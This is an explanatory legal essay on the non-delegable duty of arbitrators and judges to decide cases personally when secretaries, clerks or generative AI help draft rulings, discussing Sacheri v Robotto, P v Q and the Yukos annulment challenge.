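# What a human decision-maker must personally do when AI helps write a ruling

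## Why a decision-maker has to decide in person

The law generally expects the judge or arbitrator appointed to a case to decide it personally. Law clerks and arbitral secretaries often write drafts that the decision-maker corrects and signs, and generative AI now does some of the same work. *Fabrication and Delegation* (Bell 2025), by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, describes a court in Frankfurt where an IBM tool proposes facts and reasoning for draft judgments in airline-passenger cases, of which the court receives some 10,000 to 15,000 a year. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's ruling because of the way the arbitrator had used AI. Such uses raise the question of whether a person who reviews and signs a machine's draft has decided the case. Most of the material for an answer comes from older law about human assistants.

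### Arbitrators and their awards

An arbitrator is a private person whom the parties to a dispute appoint to decide it in place of a court. Businesses often agree to arbitrate in their contract, before any dispute exists. The arbitrator's binding decision is called an award, and the arbitrator or panel that makes it is called the arbitral tribunal. Many countries have based their arbitration statutes on the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a template from the United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL 2008). Under the Model Law, the parties decide how many arbitrators to have and how to choose them. If they agree on neither, each side appoints one arbitrator and those two appoint a third. A court makes any appointment that someone fails to make within thirty days.

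Parties can be exacting about who decides their dispute. In *Jivraj v Hashwani* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered a joint venture agreement that required every arbitrator to belong to the Ismaili community. One party argued that this was religious discrimination in employment. The Court upheld the clause because an arbitrator is not the parties' employee.

An award is hard to undo. A court that sets an award aside cancels it without rehearing the merits, and Article 34 of the Model Law allows this on only six grounds. The challenger can prove that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that it had no proper notice or could not present its case, that the award went beyond the dispute the parties submitted, or that the tribunal or its procedure departed from what they had agreed. The court can also find that the law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or that the award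 conflicts with public policy. Ordinary legal error is not one of the grounds, so in a Model Law country the losing side cannot have an award set aside just because the arbitrator misread the contract. The arbitration law firm Aceris Law cites the words "only if" in the article as proof that the list is exhaustive, and notes that Singapore's courts call the ban on reviewing the merits "trite law", meaning that it is well settled.

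A party who suspects that a machine wrote the award gains little by showing that the award is wrong, and has to challenge how it was made instead. Daily Jus, an arbitration publication, considers an error-free award that an arbitrator left to AI to decide. It objects that the arbitrator handed over the decision, even if the result would have been the same. Article 34 does not list that objection as a separate ground, so a challenger has to fit it under an existing one. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) lists three possible grounds: inability to present one's case, departure from the agreed procedure, and conflict with public policy.

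### The personal mandate

Arbitrators have a duty to decide cases themselves, which lawyers call the personal mandate. In *Jivraj*, a case about employment law, the UK Supreme Court said in passing that an arbitrator "renders personal services which he cannot delegate". The judges evidently thought this needed no argument. Three arguments support it, and they have different histories.

One reason is that the parties chose their arbitrator. They may have picked her for her knowledge of shipping, her reputation for patience or, as in *Jivraj*, her membership of a community, and they have a contract with her. If someone else decides the case, they have not received what they bargained for.

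Another reason is the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, under which a person who holds a delegated power may not pass it on. Willis, in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, found that the maxim is used most often in the law of principal and agent. He described it as "at most a rule of construction", which makes it a presumption about what the giver of a power intended that other evidence of intention can displace. The same exception has long applied in arbitration. In CounselStack's report of *Potter v. Sterrett*, an 1855 Pennsylvania case, neither an agent nor an arbitrator can delegate his power "unless expressly authorized". The maxim also does not define when help with the work amounts to passing on the power.

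The last argument is that whoever decides must have heard the case. Its best-known American statement is *Morgan v. United States* (1936, reproduced by FindLaw). The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum rates that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and knew about the matter only from talking to departmental staff. A lower court struck out these allegations, but the Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary must answer them, as it recalled when the case returned in 1938 (text at OpenJurist). Under *Morgan*, the official who makes the final decision must consider the evidence personally, but someone else may collect it, as a departmental examiner had done in this case. In England, Lord Justice Diplock took a similar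 view in 1965. Where nobody alleges bias or bad faith, he said, natural justice requires only that the decision-maker base the decision on evidence and listen fairly to the people entitled to be heard (quoted by Legal Action Group).

Neither case concerned an arbitrator, but Article 18 of the Model Law gives each party "a full opportunity of presenting his case", and that opportunity is of little use if the person who hears the case will not decide it.

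Consent affects these arguments differently, so it matters which one a court relies on. Parties who chose a person can presumably agree to let that person delegate more, and the maxim allows for this. The duty to hear is harder to waive. Aceris Law says that consent to AI cannot override basic procedural fairness or the mandatory law of the seat (the place whose law governs the arbitration). Some legislatures have already limited what parties can agree to. Bell lists France, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Scotland as places where an arbitrator must be a natural person, though the French rule applies only to domestic cases. Australia has no such requirement.

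Judges owe a similar duty, but for partly different reasons. The state appoints them and the court assigns them to cases, so their duty cannot rest on the parties' choice, as an arbitrator's can. It rests on the law having given a public power to the person who holds the office. The duty to hear applies in full. The biggest difference is in the remedy, since the losing side in court can usually appeal, and an appeal court can correct the kind of legal mistake that would stand in an arbitral award. A badly drafted judgment is therefore easier to repair, whoever drafted it. An appeal is less useful against a judge who never engaged with the case, because it mainly tests the ruling, and appeal judges have little reason to ask who produced a ruling that looks sound.

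### Secretaries, clerks and machines

A tribunal secretary is a lawyer, often a junior one from the presiding arbitrator's firm, who assists the tribunal and has no vote. In 2014 the International Council for Commercial Arbitration published a guide, written by former secretaries, on what the job may include. Mr Justice Popplewell set out the guide's list in *P v Q*, a 2017 English judgment. It ranges from correspondence and hearing arrangements to legal research, procedural orders, summaries of the parties' submissions and evidence, attendance at the arbitrators' deliberations, and "appropriate parts of the award".

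Practitioners did not agree about all of this. In a 2012 survey that the guide drew on, 95% supported the use of secretaries, 68.8% were happy for them to do legal research and 60.2% for them to draft procedural orders. Support then dropped to 45.2% for drafting parts of the award and 38.7% for analysing the parties' submissions. In a second survey, of about 100 practitioners in 2013, only 16.5% would have let a secretary take part in the deliberations. The order of the two middling figures is curious. Slightly more people would let an assistant write some of the award than would let the assistant analyse the arguments, which suggests that they placed the analysis closer to the decision than the writing. (Some may only have had in mind the dull parts of an award, such as the procedural history.)

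Law clerks do comparable work for judges. They do research, write memoranda before a hearing and often write a first draft. In *P v Q*, Popplewell thought the danger of undue influence may be greater for arbitrators without judicial training than for judges, who are used to making up their own minds with a clerk's help. Popplewell, himself a judge, was giving his impression and cited no study for it.

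These arrangements are the nearest precedent for AI drafting because in both cases the drafter has no authority to decide, and the person who does checks the text and adopts it as their own. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm writing about AI in 2025, treated tribunal secretaries as the analogous earlier problem. However, there are very few decisions on secretaries anywhere in the world, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Highlights from CanArb Week 2023* (2023). Those decisions allow secretaries a broad range of tasks, as long as the tribunal does not give up its personal decision-making.

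An AI system also differs from a secretary in some respects. A secretary is a known individual with duties of confidentiality and independence, which, as Aceris Law observes, an AI system does not owe. An arbitrator may also have little idea what the system drew on or what its provider will keep. A secretary who is asked why she preferred one witness in paragraph 40 can say what persuaded her or admit that she was unsure. A chatbot will also give an explanation, but Bell reports the suspicion that such explanations are composed afterwards and do not reflect how the system reached its output.

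An AI model can also produce a draft in minutes, before anyone has read the case file. A secretary who spends two weeks on a draft of the same length works through the file as she writes, and the arbitrator can draw on what she learned.

The text itself may mislead, because AI tools sometimes invent a case, an article or a quotation, which lawyers call a hallucinated authority. Appleton's *The Arbitrator's Mandate Is Older Than AI* cites a database of hallucination cases, maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin, that held 1,455 entries by 17 May 2026. Invented sources are hard to spot in prose that otherwise reads like a competent lawyer's, and Bell concedes that judges and arbitrators "tend to respond well and positively to such work". He describes a 2023 case in which someone asked the English High Court to enforce a fabricated award worth £70 million, with large parts copied from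 a real judgment. It got past the first stage, before a judge who recalled having read the papers "with some care" and wrote that he had not been on the lookout for fraud. Nobody knows whether AI had any part in the forgery, but the case shows that an attentive reader can miss a false document that looks genuine.

### Seven acts of deciding

"Deciding" covers several kinds of work, and separating them makes the cases easier to compare. In an invented dispute, a bakery orders an oven for delivery by 1 March, under a contract that entitles it to €500 for each day of delay. The oven arrives on 31 March, so the bakery claims €15,000 for thirty days. The seller replies that a port strike caused twelve of those days, which would reduce the claim to €9,000. The contract excuses delays caused by strikes if the seller gives notice within five days. The seller produces an email giving notice, but the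 bakery's owner says it never arrived. The parties appoint a sole arbitrator.

| Act | What the arbitrator does | What a helper could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the parties or reading the record | Reads the contract, the emails and both sides' arguments, and questions the witnesses | Sort and translate the file, build a chronology |
| Framing the issues | Works out that the case turns on the strike clause and on notice | Propose a list of issues |
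| Weighing evidence | Decides whether to believe the owner about the email | Set the testimony beside the mail-server log |
| Choosing the outcome | Awards €15,000 or €9,000 | Do the arithmetic for each |
| Giving reasons | Explains why the email does or does not count as notice | Put those reasons into prose |
| Verifying the text | Checks dates, sums and quotations, and that each cited case exists and supports the point | Run a first check |
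| Taking responsibility | Signs the award and answers for it | Nothing |

The list is a tool for reading the cases and has no legal force. Other sources divide the work differently. Wolters Kluwer's *The Problem of Padawan* (2021) recognises two elements, full knowledge of the file and participation in the deliberations. Gary Born's treatise, which *P v Q* quotes, lists duties that an arbitrator cannot delegate, including deciding the case, attending hearings and deliberations, and evaluating submissions and evidence.

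Some of the tasks in the right-hand column are safer to hand over than they look, and others are less safe. If the helper writes a chronology of the oven's journey, the arbitrator still decides the case. But a summary can shift much of the decision to the helper if the arbitrator reads it instead of the file. Addleshaw Goddard warns of arbitrators who come to rely on AI summaries and stop analysing the primary materials. A list of issues carries a similar risk. If the helper leaves out the question of notice, the seller wins on the twelve days and the arbitrator never learns that notice was an issue to decide.

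There is little dispute that the outcome has to be the arbitrator's own. Where several people share the power to decide, older law required more than each person's separate approval. CounselStack's *Moore v. Ewing* reports a 1792 New Jersey case in which someone carried a finished award to each arbitrator in turn to examine and sign. The court took the principle to be that people who hold a power jointly must meet and confer.

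It is hardest to say whether giving reasons is part of deciding. Wolters Kluwer argues that a secretary who drafts the operative part of an award, after the arbitrator says what the tribunal has resolved, has written it without deciding it. Justice Aidan Xu of the Singapore High Court, whom Bell quotes, likewise sees a meaningful distinction between making a decision and writing a judgment. That seems right for an arbitrator who already knows why the bakery should win. But people also find out what they think by writing. The arbitrator may lean towards €9,000, try to explain why an email that nobody received counts as notice, and discover that she can't. If a model writes a fluent paragraph for either figure, she never runs into the difficulty that might have changed her mind. Singapore's judiciary is exploring how to use the same ability to generate drafts for different outcomes, so that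 a judge can test a conclusion against them.

How much a decision-maker must verify in person is also an open question. Appleton wants the arbitrator to check every fact, citation and line of reasoning personally, and rejects asking a model to check its own work. But having a human assistant look up the citations would not obviously change who decided about the oven. Appleton's stricter view is stronger when the arbitrator wrote none of the draft, since checking it may then be the only way she engages with the reasoning.

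The signature is the easiest act to prove. The Model Law requires it, and it appears on the last page. But an arbitrator could sign without having done any of the other six acts.

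## Taking someone else's view on the merits: Sacheri v Robotto and P v Q

In 1989 Italy's Court of Cassation held that arbitrators who knew about construction but not law had handed their decision to a lawyer. In 2017 an English judge rejected a complaint against a tribunal whose chairman had asked the secretary for a "reaction" to one side's letter. In both cases, the losing side suspected that the helper had gone beyond research or typing and told the arbitrators what to decide.

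### Arbitrators who knew construction but not law

*Sacheri v Robotto* began with a building contract that sent disputes to arbitration. Quimbee's *Sacheri (Italy) v. Robotto (Italy)*, a case summary for law students, explains that Italy had two kinds of arbitration. In informal arbitration the decision rested on the contract alone, while in formal arbitration it had to follow the law. The parties had chosen formal arbitration, but their arbitrators had no legal training. They appointed a lawyer as an expert, who wrote an award in Robotto's favour. Sacheri asked the Court of Appeal in Genoa to annul it, arguing that the lawyer had done much more than put the arbitrators' decision into words. The court upheld the award, and Sacheri appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court.

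That court agreed with Sacheri. Živković, in *The Challenge of the Yukos Award*, quotes its finding that the arbitrators had said they could decide only technical construction problems. They had therefore let a third person formulate a decision that they "were not able to conceive" and "could not critically examine once it had been drafted". The court added that arbitrators cannot delegate legal decision-making. According to Appleton, the award was annulled. Quimbee presents the point about critical examination as Sacheri's argument, not the court's finding, which leaves a small doubt about the court's reasoning.

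The quoted sentence describes an inability to conceive the draft and an inability to examine it, and the second seems to matter more. Decision-makers often adopt reasoning they could not have produced. A judge in a patent case could not have designed the drug, but can follow two chemists and explain which was more convincing. A reader commenting on Živković's article made this objection, seeing no difference in principle between a layman who analyses a lawyer's evidence and a lawyer who analyses a scientist's. The objection is fair about evidence, but the parties can see an expert's evidence and question the expert, as the same reader noted, whereas the lawyer in *Sacheri* wrote the decision itself.

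Suppose the arbitrator in the oven dispute is an engineer. She asks a lawyer whether an email that never arrived can count as notice. The lawyer says that under the governing law a notice takes effect when the sender dispatches it, and shows her the article and a case that applied it. She can read both, ask what the bakery would say in reply, and go back to the mail-server log. If she then adopts the lawyer's answer, she understands what she is adopting. But if the lawyer gives her a finished forty-page award and she cannot follow the part about notice, she can check the dates and the arithmetic, but she would be signing the award only on trust in the lawyer on the point that decides the case.

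So the court's reason holds up, at least for any part of a draft that the outcome depends on. It is harder to apply when the incapacity is partial or hidden. *Sacheri* was an easy case because the arbitrators admitted theirs. An arbitrator who can't follow an accountant's damages model is unlikely to say so, and readers won't be able to tell from a well-written award.

Appleton takes a broader rule from the case, that an outsider who does the reasoning that produces the result has replaced the decision-maker the parties chose. The passage Živković quotes supports a narrower rule, because it is based on the arbitrators' inability to check what the lawyer had written. It does not settle what a tribunal of competent lawyers may ask of an assistant.

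### The misdirected email

In the English case, *P v Q & Ors*, Popplewell (2017) gave an anonymised judgment. Q had brought claims against P for fraudulent misrepresentation and breach of warranty in an arbitration under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA). The tribunal had three experienced arbitrators, one appointed by each side and a chairman. With the parties' agreement, the chairman appointed a qualified lawyer as secretary.

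In March 2016 P's solicitors wrote to the tribunal about an order to produce documents and asked for more time. The chairman meant to forward their email to the secretary with the question "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?" but sent it to a paralegal at P's solicitors. P demanded a detailed list of everything the tribunal had delegated and copies of its internal communications. The chairman refused to hand over documents and said he had only wanted an update on which document issues were outstanding.

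P then asked the LCIA to remove all three arbitrators. A panel of three other arbitrators rejected the complaints about delegation but removed the chairman because remarks he had made at a conference raised doubts about his impartiality. P next asked the High Court to remove the two co-arbitrators. Since the chairman, who had sent the email, was no longer on the tribunal, P had to show that the co-arbitrators had delegated their own decisions or were responsible for any delegation by the chairman.

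Popplewell rejected both arguments. He held that co-arbitrators have no duty to supervise an experienced chairman, and that a court cannot remove an arbitrator who has personally done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a court probably could not remove a co-arbitrator who carefully reviewed the chairman's draft without knowing that it came from a chatbot.

P applied under section 24 of the Arbitration Act 1996, which lets a court remove an arbitrator who has failed to conduct the proceedings properly, if the failure has caused or will cause substantial injustice. Kluwer Arbitration Blog wrongly calls the case an unsuccessful "setting-aside application". P was challenging three procedural decisions, and there was no final award to set aside. A challenge to an award for serious irregularity falls under section 68 of the Act, which also requires substantial injustice. *P v Q* is therefore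 useful on an arbitrator's duty, but only indirect authority on when a breach would lead a court to set aside an award.

### Who spent how long

Apart from the email, P relied on time records. It argued that the secretary had spent so much more time than the co-arbitrators on the three decisions that they must have left the work to him.

| Decision | One co-arbitrator | The other co-arbitrator | Chairman | Secretary |
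|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing documents with a parallel arbitration (6 pages) | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.6 hours | 9 hours |
| Refusing to suspend the case (about 3 pages of analysis) | 2 hours | 4.75 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Compliance with the document order (about 65 pages) | 10 hours | 13.5 hours | 45 hours | 33 hours |

In total the secretary spent 56 hours, one co-arbitrator 15 and the other just under 20. The co-arbitrators replied that they had read the papers and formed a preliminary view before any draft reached them. After that they only had to check that the chairman's draft matched their own view of the outcome and the reasons for it. They thought an hour was reasonable for the last version of the 65-page decision, because it was the third draft they had seen.

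Popplewell looked at what each decision had required. The parties had already agreed on most of the document-sharing issue. The application to suspend the case largely repeated an earlier one. The third decision was long, but most of it summarised the arguments and then gave the same ruling for many categories of document. He found that the co-arbitrators had spent enough time on all three. He could infer little from the secretary's hours, because drafting summaries and procedural background was proper work for a secretary and would explain them.

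P's comparison of recorded hours would be useless against an arbitrator who used AI, because a model drafts in seconds and the human would account for nearly all the hours. It makes more sense to ask, as Popplewell did, whether the arbitrator personally spent enough time on the decision. Even then, an arbitrator could record ten hours and spend them agreeing with the AI's draft without examining it.

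### The test, and the advice beside it

Under the test in paragraph 65 of the judgment, the use of a secretary must not impair any arbitrator's "non-delegable and personal decision-making function". To perform that function, an arbitrator has to bring independent judgment to the decision, take account of the rival submissions, and show reasonable diligence. How much an arbitrator must do depends on the decision and the circumstances.

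The test leaves open who writes the text. Popplewell held that, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a secretary may analyse submissions and draft procedural orders. Some arbitration lawyers are stricter about drafting. Özdem's *Entrusting the Secretary to the Tribunal* quotes the Swiss arbitrator Pierre Lalive, who thought that arbitrators become reasonably sure a decision is right by choosing the words of the final draft. Sir Frank Kitto, a former judge of the High Court of Australia, thought that most people need "the throes of putting ideas down on paper" to think hard enough about a difficult case. That may well be true of a sole arbitrator, but requiring every member of a tribunal to draft would disqualify a great many co-arbitrators. Neither co-arbitrator in *P v Q* did any substantive drafting, and the judge pointed out that courts with several judges also work from one member's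 draft.

Popplewell called adjudication "often an iterative process" and saw nothing offensive in an adjudicator hearing what others think, provided that he then makes up his own mind. Gary Born's treatise has a rule against delegating the evaluation of submissions and evidence. Popplewell wrote that "process and function are not the same," and he read the rule to mean that an arbitrator may have a secretary's help with the evaluation but must not hand it over.

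His advice was more cautious. He said the safest course is never to ask a secretary for anything that involves a view on the merits, because that view may influence the tribunal more than it should. He called this best practice, but added that an arbitrator who departs from it has not necessarily failed to conduct the proceedings properly. Even if the chairman's email had asked for the secretary's opinion on P's letter, the court could not have inferred that the chairman had surrendered any part of his decision.

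Appleton treats the advice in *P v Q* as a rule when he writes that, under the judgment, a secretary may not express a view on the merits. If that were the law, an arbitrator would breach her duty simply by asking a chatbot which side should win. Under the judgment as written, asking is unwise, but whether she has breached her duty depends on what she does with the answer.

The judgment also supports her less than it first appears to. It concerned procedural decisions, and the parties had agreed to the secretary and set no limits on his tasks. Popplewell accepted that a chairman could take account of the secretary's views on the merits of "these procedural decisions". He did not have to decide whether the same holds for the outcome of a whole case, or for a helper the parties don't know about.

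### Whether a court can tell

The case for letting a decision-maker hear someone else's view on the merits rests largely on the decision-maker's experience. Judges regularly hear forceful arguments and still reach their own conclusions, so a clerk's opinion need not overpower them. Popplewell thought that hearing a secretary's view was especially unlikely to show a breach where the arbitrator was an experienced judge, as in *P v Q*. An American federal appeals court went further in *Oliva v. Heller* (1988), quoted by Özdem, calling law clerks "simply extensions of the judges at whose pleasure they serve". Wolters Kluwer also observes that parties who appoint an arbitrator rely on that person's integrity, so if the arbitrator lets a secretary decide, the problem lies with the arbitrator.

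Resisting an assistant's view takes a slightly different skill from resisting counsel's, though. A judge knows that counsel is partisan, and opposing counsel answers counsel's arguments. An assistant has no stake in the case and often gives an opinion in private, and nobody has the job of arguing against it.

A further objection is that a court cannot observe independence of mind. In *P v Q* the evidence consisted of the arbitrators' own letters, the time records and an email that reached P by accident. P had applied for disclosure of more documents and lost. CIArb Singapore, the local branch of a professional body for arbitrators, reports that counsel in that application had found no case in which a court ordered an arbitrator to give disclosure for a removal application or a challenge to an award. Wolters Kluwer's *Where Angels Fear to Tread* concludes that a party seeking removal will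 face "considerable (if not insurmountable) evidential difficulties". Courts have a reason to refuse disclosure, because it could expose the tribunal's confidential deliberations.

The earlier English case *Sonatrach v Statoil* (2014) also shows how much the arbitrators' own account matters. Sonatrach challenged an award of more than US$500 million under section 68, partly on the ground that the tribunal had improperly delegated work to its secretary. The tribunal expressly denied this, and Mr Justice Flaux rejected the challenge. Popplewell cited the case for the view that such a denial should settle the question unless someone disputes the arbitrators' honesty.

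A challenger will also struggle to rely on the award's contents. New Law Journal's *Arbitration* (2014) notes, in its digest of *Sonatrach*, that section 68 concerns due process, not whether the tribunal was right. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Half a billion dollar arbitral award upheld* (2014), Flaux doubted that a party could ever succeed under the Act's general duty of fairness by showing that the tribunal had overlooked important evidence, because only the tribunal may weigh evidence. Even if an award ignores a key document, an English court is unlikely to conclude that nobody on the tribunal read the file.

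Honesty also covers only part of the problem. P's counsel had at one stage alleged that the co-arbitrators took steps to conceal the true position. P later abandoned that allegation and did not challenge the honesty of their account, but an honest person can be wrong about what influenced her. Özdem passes on a point from the arbitration lawyer Constantine Partasides about drafts. Whoever writes the first version chooses what to emphasise and what to leave out, and a reviewer may not be able to see that anyone made those choices. An arbitrator could sincerely swear to her independence after reading a draft that never mentioned the bakery's best argument. (Psychologists study a related effect, anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls on the answer she finally gives.)

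In my view, none of this makes the test wrong, because a duty can bind people even when courts can seldom enforce it. But that difficulty makes the judge's cautious advice more important than its non-binding status suggests. If an assistant never gives an opinion on the merits, nobody has to work out afterwards how far the arbitrator relied on it.

Even if P had proved a breach, it would also have had to show substantial injustice, meaning that the decisions might have been different without the breach. Popplewell held that a party's loss of confidence in the arbitrators does not count as substantial injustice. P offered no evidence that the decisions might have changed, and after the chairman's removal the new tribunal had reconsidered all three decisions without the secretary and confirmed them. Someone challenging an AI-written award in England would face the same difficulty if the award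 happened to be right.

### Asking a chatbot before or after reading the file

Suppose the arbitrator in the oven dispute uploads both sides' submissions to a chatbot before opening them, and asks who should win. The chatbot accepts the strike defence and proposes €9,000. If she signs an award for that amount without reading the file, she fails every part of the test in *P v Q*, because she has not exercised her own judgment, considered the submissions, or been diligent.

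More probably, she reads the file afterwards and agrees. The test does not forbid this, because it applies to the decision she finally makes, and a person who has heard an opinion can still reject it. But her position is weaker than the co-arbitrators' in *P v Q*, who could say that they had formed a preliminary view before they saw a draft. The working method that Popplewell approved also began with the submissions. She would need some other sign of independence, such as notes showing that she had asked whether the seller's email had to arrive to count as notice. Those notes would be especially helpful if the chatbot had never raised the question.

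Now suppose that she reads everything first. She believes the bakery's owner and leans towards €15,000, then asks the chatbot, which replies that a notice counts from the moment it is sent. She goes back to the contract, decides this is the better reading, and switches to €9,000. That is the iterative process the judge described, and it would be odd to call it a breach when a judge may change her mind after talking to a clerk. But if she switches only because the answer sounded confident, she has given up a judgment she had already formed, and having read the file first does not make that acceptable.

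So the order of events is evidence of independence, but the law does not separately require a particular order. If an arbitrator uses a chatbot, there may be a log showing what the arbitrator asked and when. The chairman and secretary in *P v Q* spent a year working side by side in the same building, and much of what they said to each other presumably left no record. But English courts are reluctant to order disclosure from arbitrators, so a challenger might still see a chat log only if the arbitrator volunteered it or, like the chairman, sent it to the wrong person.

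The order matters much less if she cannot judge the answer. Suppose the contract is governed by the law of a country whose language she does not read, and the chatbot gives her a confident account of that country's rules on notice. Even if she studied the file for a week beforehand, she could not tell whether the account was correct. She would be in the position of the arbitrators in *Sacheri* unless she obtained something she could examine, such as a translation of the statute and the parties' arguments about what it means.

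## When an assistant writes most of the award: the Yukos case

In July 2014 three arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than US$50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside. It complained, among other things, that the tribunal's assistant, the lawyer Martin Valasek, had written most of the chapters that decided the case. This was a much harder test of how much an assistant may do than *P v Q*, which had concerned only procedural decisions. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the complaint in 2020, even assuming that Valasek had drafted large parts of the awards.

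### An assistant and 2,625 hours

Yukos was once one of Russia's biggest oil companies. According to *Hulley v Russia* (2026), an English Commercial Court judgment about enforcing the awards, from 2003 the Russian authorities sent Yukos tax demands of more than US$24 billion, which it could not pay. State-owned Rosneft ended up with its main production business, and Yukos went bankrupt. Three companies that had held most of the shares brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector. The tribunal of Yves Fortier (chairman), Charles Poncet and Stephen Schwebel held that Russia had in effect expropriated the shareholders, but cut their damages by a quarter because Yukos's own tax frauds had contributed to the loss.

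Valasek joined the case in October 2005, at the first organisational hearing. By Russia's account, which Živković summarises, Fortier told the parties that Valasek would help with administration and act as a point of contact. The award, issued almost nine years later, listed his fees as €970,562, compared with roughly €1.5 million to €2 million for each arbitrator. Since his hourly rate was less than half of theirs, Russia worked out that he had spent more hours on the case than any of them.

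Valasek billed 381 hours in the jurisdiction phase and 2,625 in the merits phase, when the arbitrators averaged 1,661 each. Russia argued that administrative work could not explain his hours, because two secretaries from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the institution that ran the case, had billed another 5,232 between them. Russia asked roughly how Valasek had spent his time, but the institution refused, saying a breakdown would conflict with the confidentiality of the tribunal's deliberations. Russia treated the refusal as an admission that he had taken part in the deliberations, because otherwise a description of his work could not reveal them.

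*The Fourth Man* (2017), a blog post critical of the tribunal, put Valasek's bill at about ten times the annual salary of a US Supreme Court clerk. The comparison is a little unfair because the bill covered almost nine years. Still, 2,625 hours is about 65 forty-hour weeks, a lot of time for someone who was supposed to be a point of contact.

### Working out who wrote a passage

Russia then hired two linguists, Carole Chaski and Walter Daelemans, to find out what Valasek had written. Authorship analysis relies on habits that writers hardly notice, such as where they put "however" in a sentence, whether they write "whilst" or put a comma before "and", and whether they like long strings of subordinate clauses. A single habit proves little, because thousands of people share it, but dozens of them together can distinguish one writer from a few others.

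An analyst uses a computer to count such features in texts that each candidate is known to have written, and builds a profile of each person from the counts. A careful analyst also tests the profiles on other texts by the same people to see how often the program identifies the right author. The program then compares each disputed passage with the profiles and picks the closest. In the Yukos case, the candidates were Valasek and the three arbitrators, and the profiles came from their earlier writings.

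Both experts examined the chapters of the final award on preliminary objections, liability and the amount of damages. Chaski concluded with more than 95% certainty that Valasek had written at least 60 to 70% of them. Daelemans concluded with the same certainty that Valasek had written at least 41%. The two results are compatible because both are minimums.

The shareholders hired two linguists, Malcolm Coulthard and Tim Grant, who objected that the awards were the joint work of several people. If Valasek drafts a paragraph, Fortier rewrites the second half, Schwebel inserts a sentence and a secretary tidies the punctuation, no single author's profile fits the result. A program that has to choose one author will misleadingly credit the whole paragraph to one person. It would also give a wrong answer if a secretary had written the paragraph and the list of candidates left out the secretaries.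 The shareholders added that Chaski and Daelemans disagreed about which passages were Valasek's. That is more damaging than the gap between their percentages, because two methods that both work should mostly pick out the same passages.

Rainey and Sharma, two English barristers who defended the ruling in *In search of certainty* (2020), called the linguistic evidence "ultimately a sterile exercise" for a long award with many redrafts. That seems too dismissive, because the reports and Valasek's hours together made it quite likely that he had written much of the reasoning, whatever the exact share. Answering a challenge in another arbitration, Fortier stated that Valasek "did not write the tribunal's reasoning and conclusions", a narrower denial than it sounded. *The Fourth Man* objects that no part of the 600-page award is labelled as either, so nobody can tell which pages he meant.

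### Who wrote it and who decided it

In April 2016 the District Court of The Hague annulled the awards without reaching the complaint about Valasek. It held that Russia had not agreed to arbitrate, because Russia had signed the Energy Charter Treaty but never ratified it. On 18 February 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed, so it had to consider Russia's other grounds, including that complaint.

The Court of Appeal doubted the linguistic reports and did not accept that the other members of a panel usually change only a phrase or two of a draft. But it left the experts' dispute undecided and assumed, for the sake of argument, that Valasek had supplied drafts for the three chapters and that the arbitrators had used them in whole or in part.

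In paragraph 6.6.6, the court declined to infer from the linguistic evidence that Valasek had decided anything. The linguists could establish who had probably written a text, but not whether he had acted independently or "on the instructions and under the responsibility of someone else" (translation quoted by Puertas and Álvarez in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*). Nobody outside the tribunal knew when he had written it, either. If the arbitrators settled a point among themselves and then told Valasek to write it up, his draft came too late to influence them.

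The court did not draw any conclusion from Valasek's hours or the institution's refusal to break them down either. Russia had called sorting and summarising the file "precise but simple handiwork", but the judges answered that this work takes a great deal of time in a case of this size. They also held that the institution's appeal to confidentiality did not show that Valasek had joined the deliberations.

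Russia proposed a line between memoranda that summarise the parties' arguments, which an assistant could perhaps write, and the decisive parts of the award, which the arbitrators had to write themselves. The court thought this line was not always clear. Much of the award consisted of summaries, and a proper memorandum could have become the basis for part of it. This reasoning is convincing for the summaries, but less so for the sentences that choose between the arguments. In the oven dispute, a helper who only summarised the arguments could supply the paragraph recording that the seller relies on its email, but not the one holding that the email counts as notice.

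The court gave its main answer in paragraph 6.6.10. It accepted that an assistant's draft can be slanted or incomplete, even when the arbitrators have given detailed instructions. It is then up to the arbitrators to "check these texts for correctness and completeness". Their decision to assume responsibility for the drafts, with or without changes, is what matters in the end. The court noted that Russia had not alleged that the arbitrators adopted the drafts indiscriminately.

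The arbitration rules in the case did not address whether an assistant could write parts of an award, and the court found no unwritten rule against it (paragraph 6.6.14). The tribunal could therefore choose how much drafting to hand over, as long as the arbitrators took the decisions themselves "without the influence of third parties". A breach of the tribunal's mandate would justify annulment only if it was serious, as it would be if the arbitrators had delegated substantive decisions to Valasek or if he had had final responsibility for any part of the awards.

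The phrase about influence is stricter than *P v Q*, which lets an arbitrator hear a secretary's opinion. It is also hard to reconcile with the court's tolerance of slanted drafts, because reading a slanted draft exposes an arbitrator to its writer's influence. The judges probably meant only that nobody but the arbitrators may make the decision.

Russia also argued that Valasek had become a fourth arbitrator and that Dutch law requires an odd number. The court rejected this argument because the three appointed arbitrators had signed the awards.

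### Whether there was a rule against drafting

Russia's claim of an unwritten rule had some support. George Bermann, a law professor at Columbia, wrote in an expert opinion for the American proceedings to enforce the awards that arbitrators and practitioners generally consider it impermissible for a secretary to produce even a first draft of the substantive parts, however carefully the tribunal reviews it. He cited a 2015 Queen Mary University of London survey, based on 763 questionnaires and 105 interviews, in which over 87% of respondents opposed letting secretaries draft those parts or discuss the merits with the arbitrators. Bermann's summary gives one figure for both activities, so we can't tell from it how many respondents objected to the drafting alone.

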